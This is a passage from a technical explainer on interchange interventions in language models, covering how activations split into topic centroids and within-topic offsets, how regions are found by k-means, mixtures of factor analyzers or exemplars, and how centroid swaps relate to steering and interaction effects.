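# Interchange interventions that separate topic-level from within-topic information in language model activations

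## What are the topic part and the within-topic part of an activation?

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal numbers with those from a run on a second input, lets the computation continue, and checks whether the output changes. Researchers use these experiments to find out which internal numbers a trained model relies on, and for what.

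The experiments described here test a narrow version of that question in language models. When a model processes a text about film, its internal state resembles its states on other film texts but differs from them in ways particular to that text. The experiments test whether an experimenter can change the shared part without changing the particular part, or the reverse, and whether the output then changes to match.

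### Activations, centroids and offsets

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things: an attention step moves information between token positions, and a step called the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step throws the old vector away. Both add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

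$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ holds the starting vectors of the tokens and the other terms are what each layer has contributed so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) This running sum is the residual stream. An activation, from here on, is the value of that sum at one layer and one token position. Call it $x$.

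Activations clump. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, mapped the activations of two mid-sized models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and found regions that gather related texts or related uses of a word. One region in Llama covers film genres, and another sits on the word "National". The mean of the activations in region $k$ is its centroid, $\mu_k$. Whatever remains of a particular activation after subtracting the centroid is its offset, $r$. So

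$$x = \mu_k + r$$

and this is exact, because $r$ is by definition the remainder. A researcher can get the regions by averaging over texts that someone has labelled by topic, or by fitting a statistical model that finds the clumps without labels, which is the next section's business.

Six invented activations, each with only two coordinates, illustrate the split. Three come from texts about film and three from texts about sport, and each text contains a positive or negative judgement.

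| Text | Topic | Judgement | Activation $x$ | Centroid $\mu$ | Offset $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | film | negative | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| 2 | film | positive | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | film | negative | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 4 | sport | positive | (7, 3) | (8, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| 5 | sport | negative | (8, 0) | (8, 2) | (0, −2) |
| 6 | sport | positive | (9, 3) | (8, 2) | (1, 1) |

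The overall mean $m$ is (5, 2), and the squared distances of the six points from it add up to 70. Each centroid lies 3 away from the overall mean, so the centroids account for 6 × 9 = 54 of that. The squared lengths of the offsets account for the other 16. In general, with $n_k$ points in topic $k$,

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - m \rVert^2 = \sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - m \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2$$

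The cross terms vanish because the offsets within each topic sum to zero. Dividing the sums of squares by six gives the variances. About 77% of the variance here lies between topics and 23% within them.

Variance measures how far activations spread, not how later layers use that spread, so the between-topic part can account for more than three times as much variance as the within-topic part and still have no effect on the output. Suppose the rest of the model only reports the judgement, by checking whether the second coordinate exceeds 2. It then gets all six texts right and ignores the first coordinate. Both centroids have the same second coordinate, so the between-topic part, which is 77% of the variance, doesn't affect the output.

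### Why reading the topic off an activation isn't enough

Researchers usually start looking for a property inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. For the six points above, a probe that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds 5 identifies the topic every time, even though the model in that example never uses the first coordinate. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a disconnect between the probe and the original model. The researcher builds the probe afterwards, and its success depends on both the activation and the probe.

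Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that takes three numbers and outputs their sum. One of its three hidden units holds the sum of the first two numbers, one holds the third number, and one holds the sum of all three. Only the last unit has a nonzero output weight, so a probe can read the partial sum perfectly from a unit that has no effect on the output.

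Trained networks show the same pattern, though less starkly. The same paper tested BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found information about how the two sentences' object phrases relate at nearly every location tested, but interventions found only a few locations where that information affected the answer. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Pythia-6.9B
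 could continue sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with the right pronoun. A linear probe recovered gender with 100% accuracy from almost every layer and position. Swapping a learned one-dimensional part of the activation (a later section explains how it is learned) changed the pronoun at far fewer of those locations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that probes can recover a linguistic property even when the model cannot use it for its task.

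Topic looks like an especially bad case for probes. If a text contains the word "goalkeeper", the starting vector for that word already carries information about the topic before any layer runs, and that vector stays in the running sum unless a later layer cancels it. A probe should therefore be able to read topic from activations almost anywhere, whether or not the model uses it.

### Swapping instead of reading

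An intervention gets round this by changing the activation and watching the output. The running example from here on uses four short texts:

- "The film was superb."
- "The film was dreadful."
- "The match was superb."
- "The match was dreadful."

The experimenter adds either "Subject:" or "Verdict:" after each text. The correct answer to "Subject:" is "film" or "sport", and the correct answer to "Verdict:" is "good" or "bad". The four texts cover every combination of topic and judgement. If every film text were positive and every sport text negative, the experimenter could not distinguish an intervention that changed the topic from one that changed the judgement.

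An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces activation values in a model's run on one input, the base, with values from its run on another, the source. For example, the base could be "The film was superb" and the source "The match was dreadful", with the same ending added to both. The experimenter runs the model on the source and saves its activation at, say, layer 15 and the last token. The experimenter then runs the model on the base, replaces all or part of its activation at the same layer and token with the saved values, and lets the remaining layers run. The changed run is identical to the ordinary base run up to that point, so any difference in the answer comes from the replaced values.

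A whole-state patch replaces the whole activation. Late in the model, at the last token, it should change the answer after "Subject:" from "film" to "sport" and the answer after "Verdict:" from "good" to "bad", because by then that vector holds nearly everything the answer depends on. Such a change shows that the activation at that layer and token affects both answers. To learn which part of the activation affects which answer, the experimenter has to replace one part and keep the other.

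An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one. Barez and colleagues point out that when an experiment deletes information, redundant copies or other pathways can preserve the behaviour. The same is true of swaps. If the experimenter patches too early, later attention steps can still retrieve the topic from the word "film". A changed answer can also mislead when the patch covers only part of an activation, as two later sections discuss.

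### Scoring the swaps

To score a set of swaps, a researcher uses a causal model to predict the output of each. Here the causal model is a toy program with two variables, topic and judgement, that prints the topic after "Subject:" and the judgement after "Verdict:". To test whether some part of the activation carries the judgement, the researcher runs the program on the base text of each pair with the judgement taken from the source text, and runs the language model on the base with that part of its activation taken from the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree.

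IIA can be high even when a patch has no effect. The four texts give 16 ordered pairs, counting each text paired with itself, and in 8 of them base and source express the same judgement. After "Verdict:", a patch that does nothing agrees with the program on those 8 pairs and scores 50%. Geiger, Lu and colleagues dealt with this by focusing on pairs where the swap changes the causal model's output. A patch that does nothing scores zero on those pairs.

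IIA can also be below 100% when the model answers every input correctly without intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) describes a network that correctly computes the logical AND of two inputs in all four cases. The hypothesis is that each of its two hidden units carries one input. But each unit also picks up a little of the other input, and only 26 of the 32 possible swaps produce the output the hypothesis predicts, an IIA of 81.25%.

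The network outputs "true" when its two units add up to more than 1. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we replace the base's first unit with the source's. The units are then 0.45 and 0.50, which add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false" where the hypothesis predicts "true". No ordinary input ever puts the network in this state. Similarly, combining the centroid of one topic with an offset from another may give a vector that no real text would produce, and the model may respond to it oddly.

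### The hypothesis and its rivals

The interventions test whether later layers read the topic from the centroid and finer content from the offset. If they do, replacing the film centroid with the sport centroid in the activation for "The film was superb", while keeping its offset, should change the subject to "sport" and leave the verdict at "good". Keeping the film centroid but using the offset from "The match was dreadful" should leave the subject at "film" and change the verdict to "bad".

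Some of the motivation comes from an experiment by Shafran and colleagues. When they pushed activations towards the centroid of the film-genre region, the model favoured words like "thriller", "horror" and "comedy". When they moved activations along individual directions within the region, the model favoured narrower sets of words, such as "detective", "espionage" and "spy".

They also ran a more formal test on Gemma-2-2B, using a benchmark of swap experiments called *MIB* (2025). For facts about places (continent, language, country), a method that could use only centroids scored 86, 64 and 59, about the same as when it could also use the directions of variation around them. On a multiple-choice task, where the model has to track the right answer's position, the same restriction cut the score from 80 to 39. These results are suggestive, but a place's continent isn't a topic in the sense that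 film is. Some regions are also as narrow as the uses of a single word, so their centroids can hold much of what most people would call detail.

There is also a reason for doubt in the architecture. Later layers receive $x$ as a single vector, with no mark on it to show where the centroid stops and the offset starts. If some component reads $x$ along a direction $w$, what it gets is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu_k + w \cdot r$$

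and it can tell topics apart reliably only if the first term differs between topics by more than the second term varies within them. In the table above this holds along the first coordinate, where the centroids are 6 apart and the offsets never exceed 1. Along the second coordinate the centroids coincide and the offsets carry the judgement. The invented points fit the hypothesis because someone invented them that way, and a trained model is under no obligation to be so tidy.

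On a rival account, both parts carry both kinds of information. Suppose film texts in the sample are more positive on average than sport texts. Then the film centroid contains some positivity, and swapping centroids will shift the sentiment answer as well as the topic answer. Offsets could also carry topic information, since an offset typical of horror films presumably contains some information about film. Either swap would then shift both answers. The 39 that survived on the multiple-choice task might be a sign of this, though lucky guesses could account for some of the 39.

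The other rival explanation is that the split is only the analyst's description, and the model doesn't use it. The variance identity holds for any grouping. Grouping the same six points by judgement instead of topic lowers the between-group share from 77% to 24% without moving any point, and these shares can't tell us which grouping the model uses, if it uses either. Even if the model doesn't use the topic grouping, a centroid swap might still change the output, because moving an activation a long way in almost any direction can do that. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the split until someone compares it with the effect of an equally large move between the means of arbitrary groups.

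The worry grows as the method for choosing the parts becomes more flexible. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever causal model the researcher has in mind. Researchers have little freedom to force such a match with centroids and offsets once the regions are fixed, but they have more with subspaces trained to produce the predicted answer.

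## How are topic regions and their centroids found?

Both the centroid and the offset depend on which activations the researcher groups together, whether by topic labels or with an algorithm that ignores labels.

### Averaging over labelled texts

To get labelled means, the researcher collects texts on film and sport, runs the model on each text, and saves one activation per text at a chosen layer. This can be, for example, the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. The researcher then averages the saved activations for each topic.

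Activations share a large common component whatever the text is about, so the means of two unrelated topics can be very similar. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) removes this component by subtracting the overall average from the mean of the target texts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) subtracts the mean of the topic means instead, so that topics with more texts don't get more weight. Neither correction affects a centroid swap, because the swap uses only the difference between two centroids and the common component cancels.

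The mean activation for a label reflects whatever the texts under that label have in common, which may not be what the researcher intended. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) describes centroids built from questions that share an answer. When questions were grouped by the answer the model gave, right or wrong, the centroids identified that answer for 86% to 94% of test questions late in the network. When questions were grouped by the true answer, the centroids identified the true answer for only 61% to 75%. The activations followed the answer the model was about to give, so grouping by the true answer mixed questions that the model answered differently.

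The share of variance that labelled groups capture also depends heavily on the labels and the layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the identity of the current token explains 90% of the variance at GPT-2's input, where the vector holds little else because no layer has run yet. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups activations near the end of several models by the next token and finds that 79% to 91% of the variance lies within groups, except in GPT-2 XL, where 69% does. Neither paper groups activations by topic, but their results show how much the share of variance within groups can vary.

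### Clustering with k-means

K-means needs no labels. The researcher picks a number of clusters, $K$, and some starting centroids. The algorithm assigns every activation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each step lowers, or at worst leaves unchanged, the total squared distance

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{k(i)} \rVert^2$$

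where $k(i)$ is the cluster of activation $i$. This is the within-group term of the variance identity given earlier. The total variance is fixed, so k-means is looking for the grouping that puts as much variance as possible between groups. For the six invented points, the best grouping with $K=2$ is film against sport.

That sum does not involve topics, so the clusters found in real activations may not match any label a person would choose. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applied k-means with 12 clusters to activations from gpt-oss-20b, averaged over each sentence of the model's reasoning. Separate annotations labelled each sentence's role in the reasoning. The normalised mutual information between clusters and annotations was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means that the cluster gives no information about the label and 1 means that each determines the other. The paper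 therefore refers to its clusters by number.

The same study tried HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves the points between them unassigned. It left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. K-means assigns every point to one of exactly $K$ clusters, even in data with no cluster structure, so its clusters are not evidence that the activations form dense groups.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

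K-means also measures distance the same way in every direction, as if each region were a ball. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, learns a shape for each region as well as a centre. Shafran and colleagues believe they were the first to apply MFA to language models.

An MFA treats each activation as the result of a random process. The process picks region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, starts at that region's centroid, moves some distance along a few directions, and adds noise:

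$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \epsilon, \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

The columns of the matrix $W_k$ are the loadings, the region's directions of local variation. The vector $z_k$ holds one coordinate per loading. The noise covariance $\Psi$ is diagonal, so the noise in one coordinate of the activation is independent of the noise in the others, and all regions share the same $\Psi$. Activations from region $k$ then have covariance

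$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

which makes the region an ellipsoid, stretched along its loadings.

Given an activation, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it came from region $k$:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

This probability is called the region's responsibility for the activation. Because the formula includes $C_k$, a region that stretches far in one direction can have the highest responsibility for an activation that is closer to another region's centroid. An activation unlike anything in the training text is still assigned to a region, even if none fits it well.

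The best estimate of the coordinates within region $k$ is

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k)$$

This is a least-squares fit of the offset by the loadings, shrunk towards zero to allow for noise. In the earlier table, the film region has centroid (2, 2), and text 2 has offset (0, 2) from it. If the region has a single loading (0, 1) and a noise variance of 0.25 in each coordinate, the formula gives $\hat z = 4/(1+4) \times 2 = 1.6$, so the loading accounts for (0, 1.6) of the offset and leaves (0, 0.4). An MFA therefore splits an activation into the centroid, the part of the offset that the loadings describe, and a remainder.

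Training adjusts all the centroids, loadings, region probabilities and noise variances together, by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood of the activations in each batch of size $B$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

At a minimum of this loss, each centroid is the average of all activations, weighted by the region's responsibility for each one. Shafran and colleagues initialize the centroids with k-means and the loadings with random numbers. With fully random centroids, training took about 39,000 steps to converge instead of 28,000 and ended with a worse fit.

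### Why a single loading has no fixed meaning

The loadings enter the likelihood only through $W_k W_k^\top$. If $Q$ is any rotation, then

$$(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^\top = W_k Q Q^\top W_k^\top = W_k W_k^\top$$

so $W_k$ and $W_k Q$ fit the data equally well. Suppose a film region has two loadings, one running from comedy to horror and the other from cinema to television. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives one loading that mixes horror with television and another that mixes horror with cinema. No quantity of data could favour one pair over the other.

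The data determine the subspace that the loadings span and how far activations spread within it, but not the individual loadings. This limits what can be concluded from the word lists quoted earlier, where moving along one loading favoured "detective", "espionage" and "spy". Shafran and colleagues offer such lists only as qualitative evidence. Replacing the whole term $W_k \hat z_k$ avoids this problem, because rotating the loadings rotates the coordinates to match and leaves the product unchanged.

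### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, one for each combination of model, layer and number of regions (about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000). They used layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, which are roughly one third and two thirds of the way through each model. They gave each region ten loadings and trained each MFA on 100 million activations on text from The Pile, a large public dataset.

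They gave GPT-5-mini 25 contexts that fit a region well and had it decide whether the region was broad (a theme with variety inside it, such as film genres) or narrow (little more than one word or fixed phrase). As a check, three people labelled 29 of the regions, and their labels all matched each other's and GPT-5-mini's.

As the number of regions grew, most regions in Gemma became narrow and tended to collect occurrences of one token. In Llama, most regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000 of them. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' normalisation and attention might explain this, but they didn't test it.

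They also labelled loadings as semantic if the texts at one end shared a meaning, and as syntactic if they shared a form, such as capital letters or punctuation. Broad regions had more semantic loadings and narrow regions more syntactic ones. These labels are less trustworthy because the human annotators' agreement with each other on 58 loadings was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and because the loadings are arbitrary up to rotation.

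Topics also spread over several regions. One neighbourhood in Llama covers emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. For 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs, Shafran and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge how many of the three nearest regions shared each region's main theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. They give no rate for randomly chosen regions, so it's hard to judge how far above chance the 61% is.

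These findings mean that a topic such as film may not have a single centroid to swap. It may have a dozen, and in Gemma the region nearest to a film text may belong to the word "film" or even to "the", in which case swapping its centroid is closer to swapping a word than a topic. A researcher who wants to swap a named topic therefore has to use labels to find it. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten methods for locating concepts such as animals and countries, fits an MFA without labels and then uses labelled examples to choose the single region most associated with the concept. This leaves out part of any concept that spans several regions.

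### How well the regions describe activations

Shafran and colleagues tested MFA by using it to rebuild 10 million activations from Wikipedia text and measuring the squared error. They compared it with k-means, which rebuilds each activation as its nearest centroid, and with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it uses the same dictionary across the whole space.

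| Activations | K-means, 8K | MFA, 8K | MFA, 32K | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.265 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 6.622 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of regions, so adding the loadings removes roughly a quarter to a third of the squared error that centroids alone leave. Most of the offset still lies outside the ten loading directions, so swapping only $W_k \hat z_k$ leaves most of the within-region information in place.

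MFA's results against sparse autoencoders are mixed. According to the paper's text, the autoencoders have lower error in every setting, but in its figures MFA has lower error in 4 of the 12 comparisons. Three of those are at Llama's layer 8, where even k-means beats the autoencoder. A dictionary of about 131,000 directions should do better than a list of centroids alone, so the layer 8 results look more like a problem with the autoencoder at that layer than a success for MFA.

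MFA did much better than sparse autoencoders on interpretability. Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations per method into parts and had judges decide which parts made sense. They then divided the summed length of the parts that made sense by the summed length of all parts. This interpretable fraction averaged 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders.

The gap is less informative than it looks because the two methods were tested differently. For the autoencoders, a language model checked whether an existing description of each active direction was relevant to the token. For the within-region part of an MFA, graduate students compared the ten activations closest to the one being judged with the ten farthest from it, all in the same region, and decided whether the close ones shared a concept that the far ones lacked. A group of ten examples is easier to interpret than a one-line description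 of a direction.

Weighting by length probably raises MFA's score too. Its centroids are measured from zero, so each one includes the large component common to all activations. When a centroid is labeled "film genres", the score counts that shared component as interpretable too. If a centroid had length 10 and the within-region part length 2, the score would be 0.83 even if nobody could interpret the within-region part.

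### When the mean is not a real activation

All the methods so far represent a region by an average of activations, which may not be an activation the model ever produces. The film centroid in the earlier table is (2, 2), but no film text has that activation. The centroid falls exactly on the boundary between positive and negative judgements because it averages over both. Rumbelow (2026) raises this objection in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, along with a practical one. When an algorithm processes activations one at a time and keeps a running mean for each cluster, the means move as the clusters grow. In her trials, this often produced huge clusters that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data.

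Her alternative builds each region around a real activation, called an exemplar. The algorithm first subtracts a fixed centre from each activation and scales the result to length 1. If the activation is within a threshold distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest one's region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar, and its position never changes. The algorithm stops when a whole batch of activations creates no new regions. The researcher sets the threshold, which together with the data determines the number of regions. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, tightening the threshold in steps raised the number of regions from 203 to 20,295.

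Rumbelow also stores the mean of each region, so means and exemplars can be compared directly. On a benchmark that measures how well a region separates texts containing a concept from texts without it, means scored higher than exemplars at all five thresholds tested. At the best threshold, the means scored 0.937 and the exemplars 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that averaging removes details that interfere with detecting the concept. But the benchmark only tests reading information from activations, so it doesn't show that later layers would process a mean as they would a normal activation.

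Those details would also interfere with a swap. If the six texts arrive in order, text 1 at (1, 1) becomes the film exemplar and text 4 at (7, 3) the sport exemplar. Replacing the film exemplar with the sport exemplar shifts an activation by (6, 2), which moves text 3 from (3, 1) to (9, 3) and changes its judgement from negative to positive. Using the difference between the two topic means, (6, 0), moves text 3 to (9, 1) and keeps its judgement negative. An experiment on topic needs the details of individual texts to average out, but the difference between two exemplars still includes them.

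Exemplars also depend on the order of the texts. Rumbelow rebuilt her regions with five different orders and matched regions across them by the direction of their means. The 20% of regions she predicted would be most stable had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the 20% she predicted would be least stable.

### How the number of regions changes the split

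With $K=2$, k-means divides the six invented points into film and sport, and the judgement stays in the offsets. With $K=4$, the best grouping is negative film texts, positive film texts, positive sport texts and the one negative sport text, and the between-group share of the variance rises from 77% to 94%. The activations are the same, but the judgement, which was within-topic information at $K=2$, is now entirely in the centroids. Swapping a negative film centroid for a positive sport centroid would therefore change the answers about both topic and judgement.

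Rumbelow saw this happen in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. She gave it 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", using three colours, and built regions from the activation at the last token. A loose threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour. A tighter one gave seven, which matched the six ordered pairs of colours almost perfectly. Neither threshold grouped the prompts by the colour in brackets alone. Her explanation is that activations group first by their heaviest feature, and each finer level splits the existing regions by a lighter feature, so the number of regions multiplies.

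Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trace the difficulty to the assumption that each activation belongs to one region. If an activation is a sum of several independent factors, such as topic, language and tone, a mixture needs a separate region for every combination. On synthetic data built as sums of known factors, MFA either broke the factors into pieces or merged them. Their own method, which lets several low-dimensional blocks be active at once, recovered 93% to 97% of each factor's variance. However, they designed the test data to match their method's assumptions, and their experiments on real networks used image models, so it is still unclear how much this matters for topics in text.

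The data don't seem to determine a single right number of regions. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), k-means on a language model's output word vectors gives a cluster of word stems at $K=10$, one of economic terms at 1,000 and one of words about bees at 5,000, each reasonable at its own scale. Automatic criteria for choosing the number also disagree. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applied several to numerical representations of model-written answers on 12 topics. HDBSCAN produced 6 to 17 clusters depending on the topic, while one type of mixture model produced 20 to 52.

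A finding that the centroid carries the topic and the offset carries the judgement therefore holds for a particular number of regions. If the researcher chooses that number after seeing which one makes the swaps work, the regions are also fitted to the hypothesis.

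## How is a centroid swapped while the offset is kept?

Once the researcher has fixed the regions, the swap itself is simple arithmetic. Suppose the base activation lies in region $i$ and the source activation in region $j$:

$$b = \mu_i + r_b, \qquad s = \mu_j + r_s$$

Two centroids and two offsets give four combinations. Two of these are the original activations and two are mixtures.

| | Base offset $r_b$ | Source offset $r_s$ |
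|---|---|---|
| Base centroid $\mu_i$ | no change: $b$ | offset swap: $o = \mu_i + r_s$ |
| Source centroid $\mu_j$ | centroid swap: $c = \mu_j + r_b$ | whole-state patch: $s$ |

In this example, the base is text 3 from the table of six invented points, and the source is text 4. Text 3 is a negative film text at (3, 1), with offset (1, −1) from the film centroid (2, 2). Text 4 is a positive sport text at (7, 3), with offset (−1, 1) from the sport centroid (8, 2). The centroid swap gives (9, 1) and the offset swap gives (1, 3). If the later layers output "sport" when the first coordinate exceeds 5 and "good" when the second exceeds 2, the centroid swap changes only the subject, from "film" to "sport", and the offset swap changes only the verdict, from "bad" to "good".

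### The centroid swap adds a fixed vector

Since $r_b = b - \mu_i$, the centroid swap is

$$c = \mu_j + (b - \mu_i) = b + (\mu_j - \mu_i)$$

The vector $\mu_j - \mu_i$ depends only on which regions the base and the source are in. For a given base, any sport text would produce the same centroid swap, so the experimenter needs the two centroids but no source text.

The centroid swap is therefore a special case of activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. In difference-in-means steering, the researcher averages the activations of texts with the concept and of texts without it, subtracts the second average from the first, multiplies the difference by a strength $\alpha$, and adds the result to the model's activations. In a centroid swap, the two groups of activations come from the two regions, and $\alpha$ is 1.

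People who steer models usually tune $\alpha$. Shafran and colleagues, who used difference-in-means as a baseline for their own steering method, tried 15 strengths and kept the best-scoring one for each concept. That is reasonable if the aim is to change the text, but a swap experiment is only meaningful if $\alpha$ is fixed. At $\alpha = 3$, text 3 would move to (21, 1), more than twice as far from the sport centroid as it started. If the answer changes to "sport" only at that strength, the experiment hasn't shown that the model uses the difference between ordinary film and sport texts to identify the topic.

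The offset swap adds $r_s - r_b$, which is different for every pair of texts, to the base activation $b$. The result equals $s + (\mu_i - \mu_j)$, the source activation with its own centroid exchanged for the base's. So the offset swap for the pair $(b, s)$ and the centroid swap for the reversed pair $(s, b)$ produce the same vector and differ only in the run that receives it. The offset swap patches it into the run on the film text, where the other tokens still include the word "film", and the reversed centroid swap patches it into the run on the sport text. If the two runs give different answers to the same question, the later layers are using information from the rest of the text, and the experimenter has patched too early or at too few tokens.

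### Moving towards a centroid also shrinks the offset

Shafran and colleagues steered with their centroids in a different way, by interpolation:

$$x \mapsto (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu_j$$

Substituting $x = \mu_i + r_b$ shows what happens to the two parts:

$$(1-\alpha)\mu_i + \alpha\mu_j + (1-\alpha)\,r_b$$

The centroid moves from film to sport as intended, but the offset shrinks by the same proportion. At $\alpha = 0.5$, text 3 moves to (5.5, 1.5) and loses half its offset. At $\alpha = 1$, every text ends up at exactly $\mu_j$, regardless of its content. If the verdict changed, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the cause was the new centroid or the shrinking of the offset that carried the verdict.

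They interpolated because they saw a centroid as a location to move towards, and the loadings as displacements to add. Interpolation also suited their purpose, since they steered from the prompt "I think that", which has hardly any content to preserve. To isolate the centroid, though, we have to keep the offset at full length, which means adding $\alpha(\mu_j - \mu_i)$ instead.

This swap requires the experimenter to know which region the base belongs to. If the base belongs to region $i$ but the experimenter subtracts the centroid of another region $k$, the result is $\mu_j + r_b + (\mu_i - \mu_k)$. The supposed offset, $r_b + (\mu_i - \mu_k)$, still contains part of the old topic.

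### Do the two parts act independently?

The table at the start has the layout of a two-by-two experiment. There are two factors, the centroid and the offset, and each has two levels, base and source. Let $f$ be some number measured at the model's output, such as the score (logit) of "sport" minus that of "film". The interaction is

$$I = f(s) - f(c) - f(o) + f(b)$$

The quantity $I = [f(s) - f(o)] - [f(c) - f(b)]$ is the effect of changing the centroid when the offset comes from the source, minus the effect of the same change when the offset comes from the base. If the centroid and the offset contribute additively, so that $f = g(\mu) + h(r)$, then $I = 0$.

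For example, let $b = (4, 1)$ and $s = (-4, -1)$, with centroids (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so that the second coordinate is the offset. Three possible readouts give the following values.

| State | Activation | $x_1$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (4, 1) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Centroid swap | (−4, 1) | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| Offset swap | (4, −1) | 4 | 3 | −4 |
| Whole-state patch | (−4, −1) | −4 | −5 | 4 |
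| Interaction | | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The readout $x_1$ depends only on the centroid, so the centroid swap has the full effect of the whole-state patch and the offset swap has none. The readout $x_1 + x_2$ also has zero interaction, but both parts affect the output. Zero interaction therefore doesn't show that a particular answer comes from one part alone. Showing that it comes from the centroid alone requires the centroid swap to match the whole-state patch and the offset swap to match the base.

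For the product $x_1 x_2$, either swap alone changes the output from 4 to −4, but the whole-state patch leaves it at 4. An experimenter who tried only the whole-state patch would conclude that nothing at this place in the model matters. This sort of readout could often be useful in language. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering, so a model that judges sentiment well has to combine the word with the topic somehow.

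Averaging the interaction over many pairs can hide it. With base (4, −1) and source (−4, 1), the product readout gives an interaction of −16, which cancels the 16 above. It's safer to report the interaction's typical magnitude as well as its average.

The interaction also depends on the scale on which $f$ is measured. Suppose the difference between the two logits is −4 for the base, 0 for the centroid swap, −2 for the offset swap and 2 for the whole-state patch. The interaction is then 0. If the model chooses only between these two answers, the probabilities of "sport" are about 0.02, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.88, which give an interaction of 0.28 for the same model. Logit differences are a better default because logits are linear in the final state (leaving the last normalisation aside), whereas the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

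In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) measured a similar interaction in real models, but between layers rather than between parts of one activation. They ran two sizes of OLMo-2 on prompts such as an instruction to say whether an animal can fly, followed by the animal. They saved the activations at the last token of the instruction and patched them into a run where a filler token replaced the instruction. Patching certain pairs of layers together, such as layers 3 and 7, helped the right answer more than the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. A linear probe could still tell the tasks apart with over 98% accuracy from the same activations, so information can be linearly separable and still have effects that don't add up.

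Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran their significance test on the ten best-performing combinations for each task, which favours pairs that work well together. Their main measure was the reciprocal rank of the answer (1 for first place, 1/2 for second), which rises only slightly between 100th and 10th place and then sharply near the top. But they saw the same pattern in the larger model's logits, so the reciprocal rank scale can't fully explain it.

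### How normalisation ties the parts together

An interaction can appear even when no component multiplies topic by content. In many current models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, each attention step and each MLP step first passes its input through a rescaling called RMSNorm. As *Angular Steering* (2025) describes it, RMSNorm maps the activation onto a sphere of fixed radius and then stretches each coordinate by a learned amount. Leaving out the constants, a component that reads along a direction $w$ gets

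$$\frac{w \cdot \mu + w \cdot r}{\lVert \mu + r \rVert}$$

The numerator splits neatly into a centroid term and an offset term, but the denominator contains both. A longer offset weakens the centroid's contribution.

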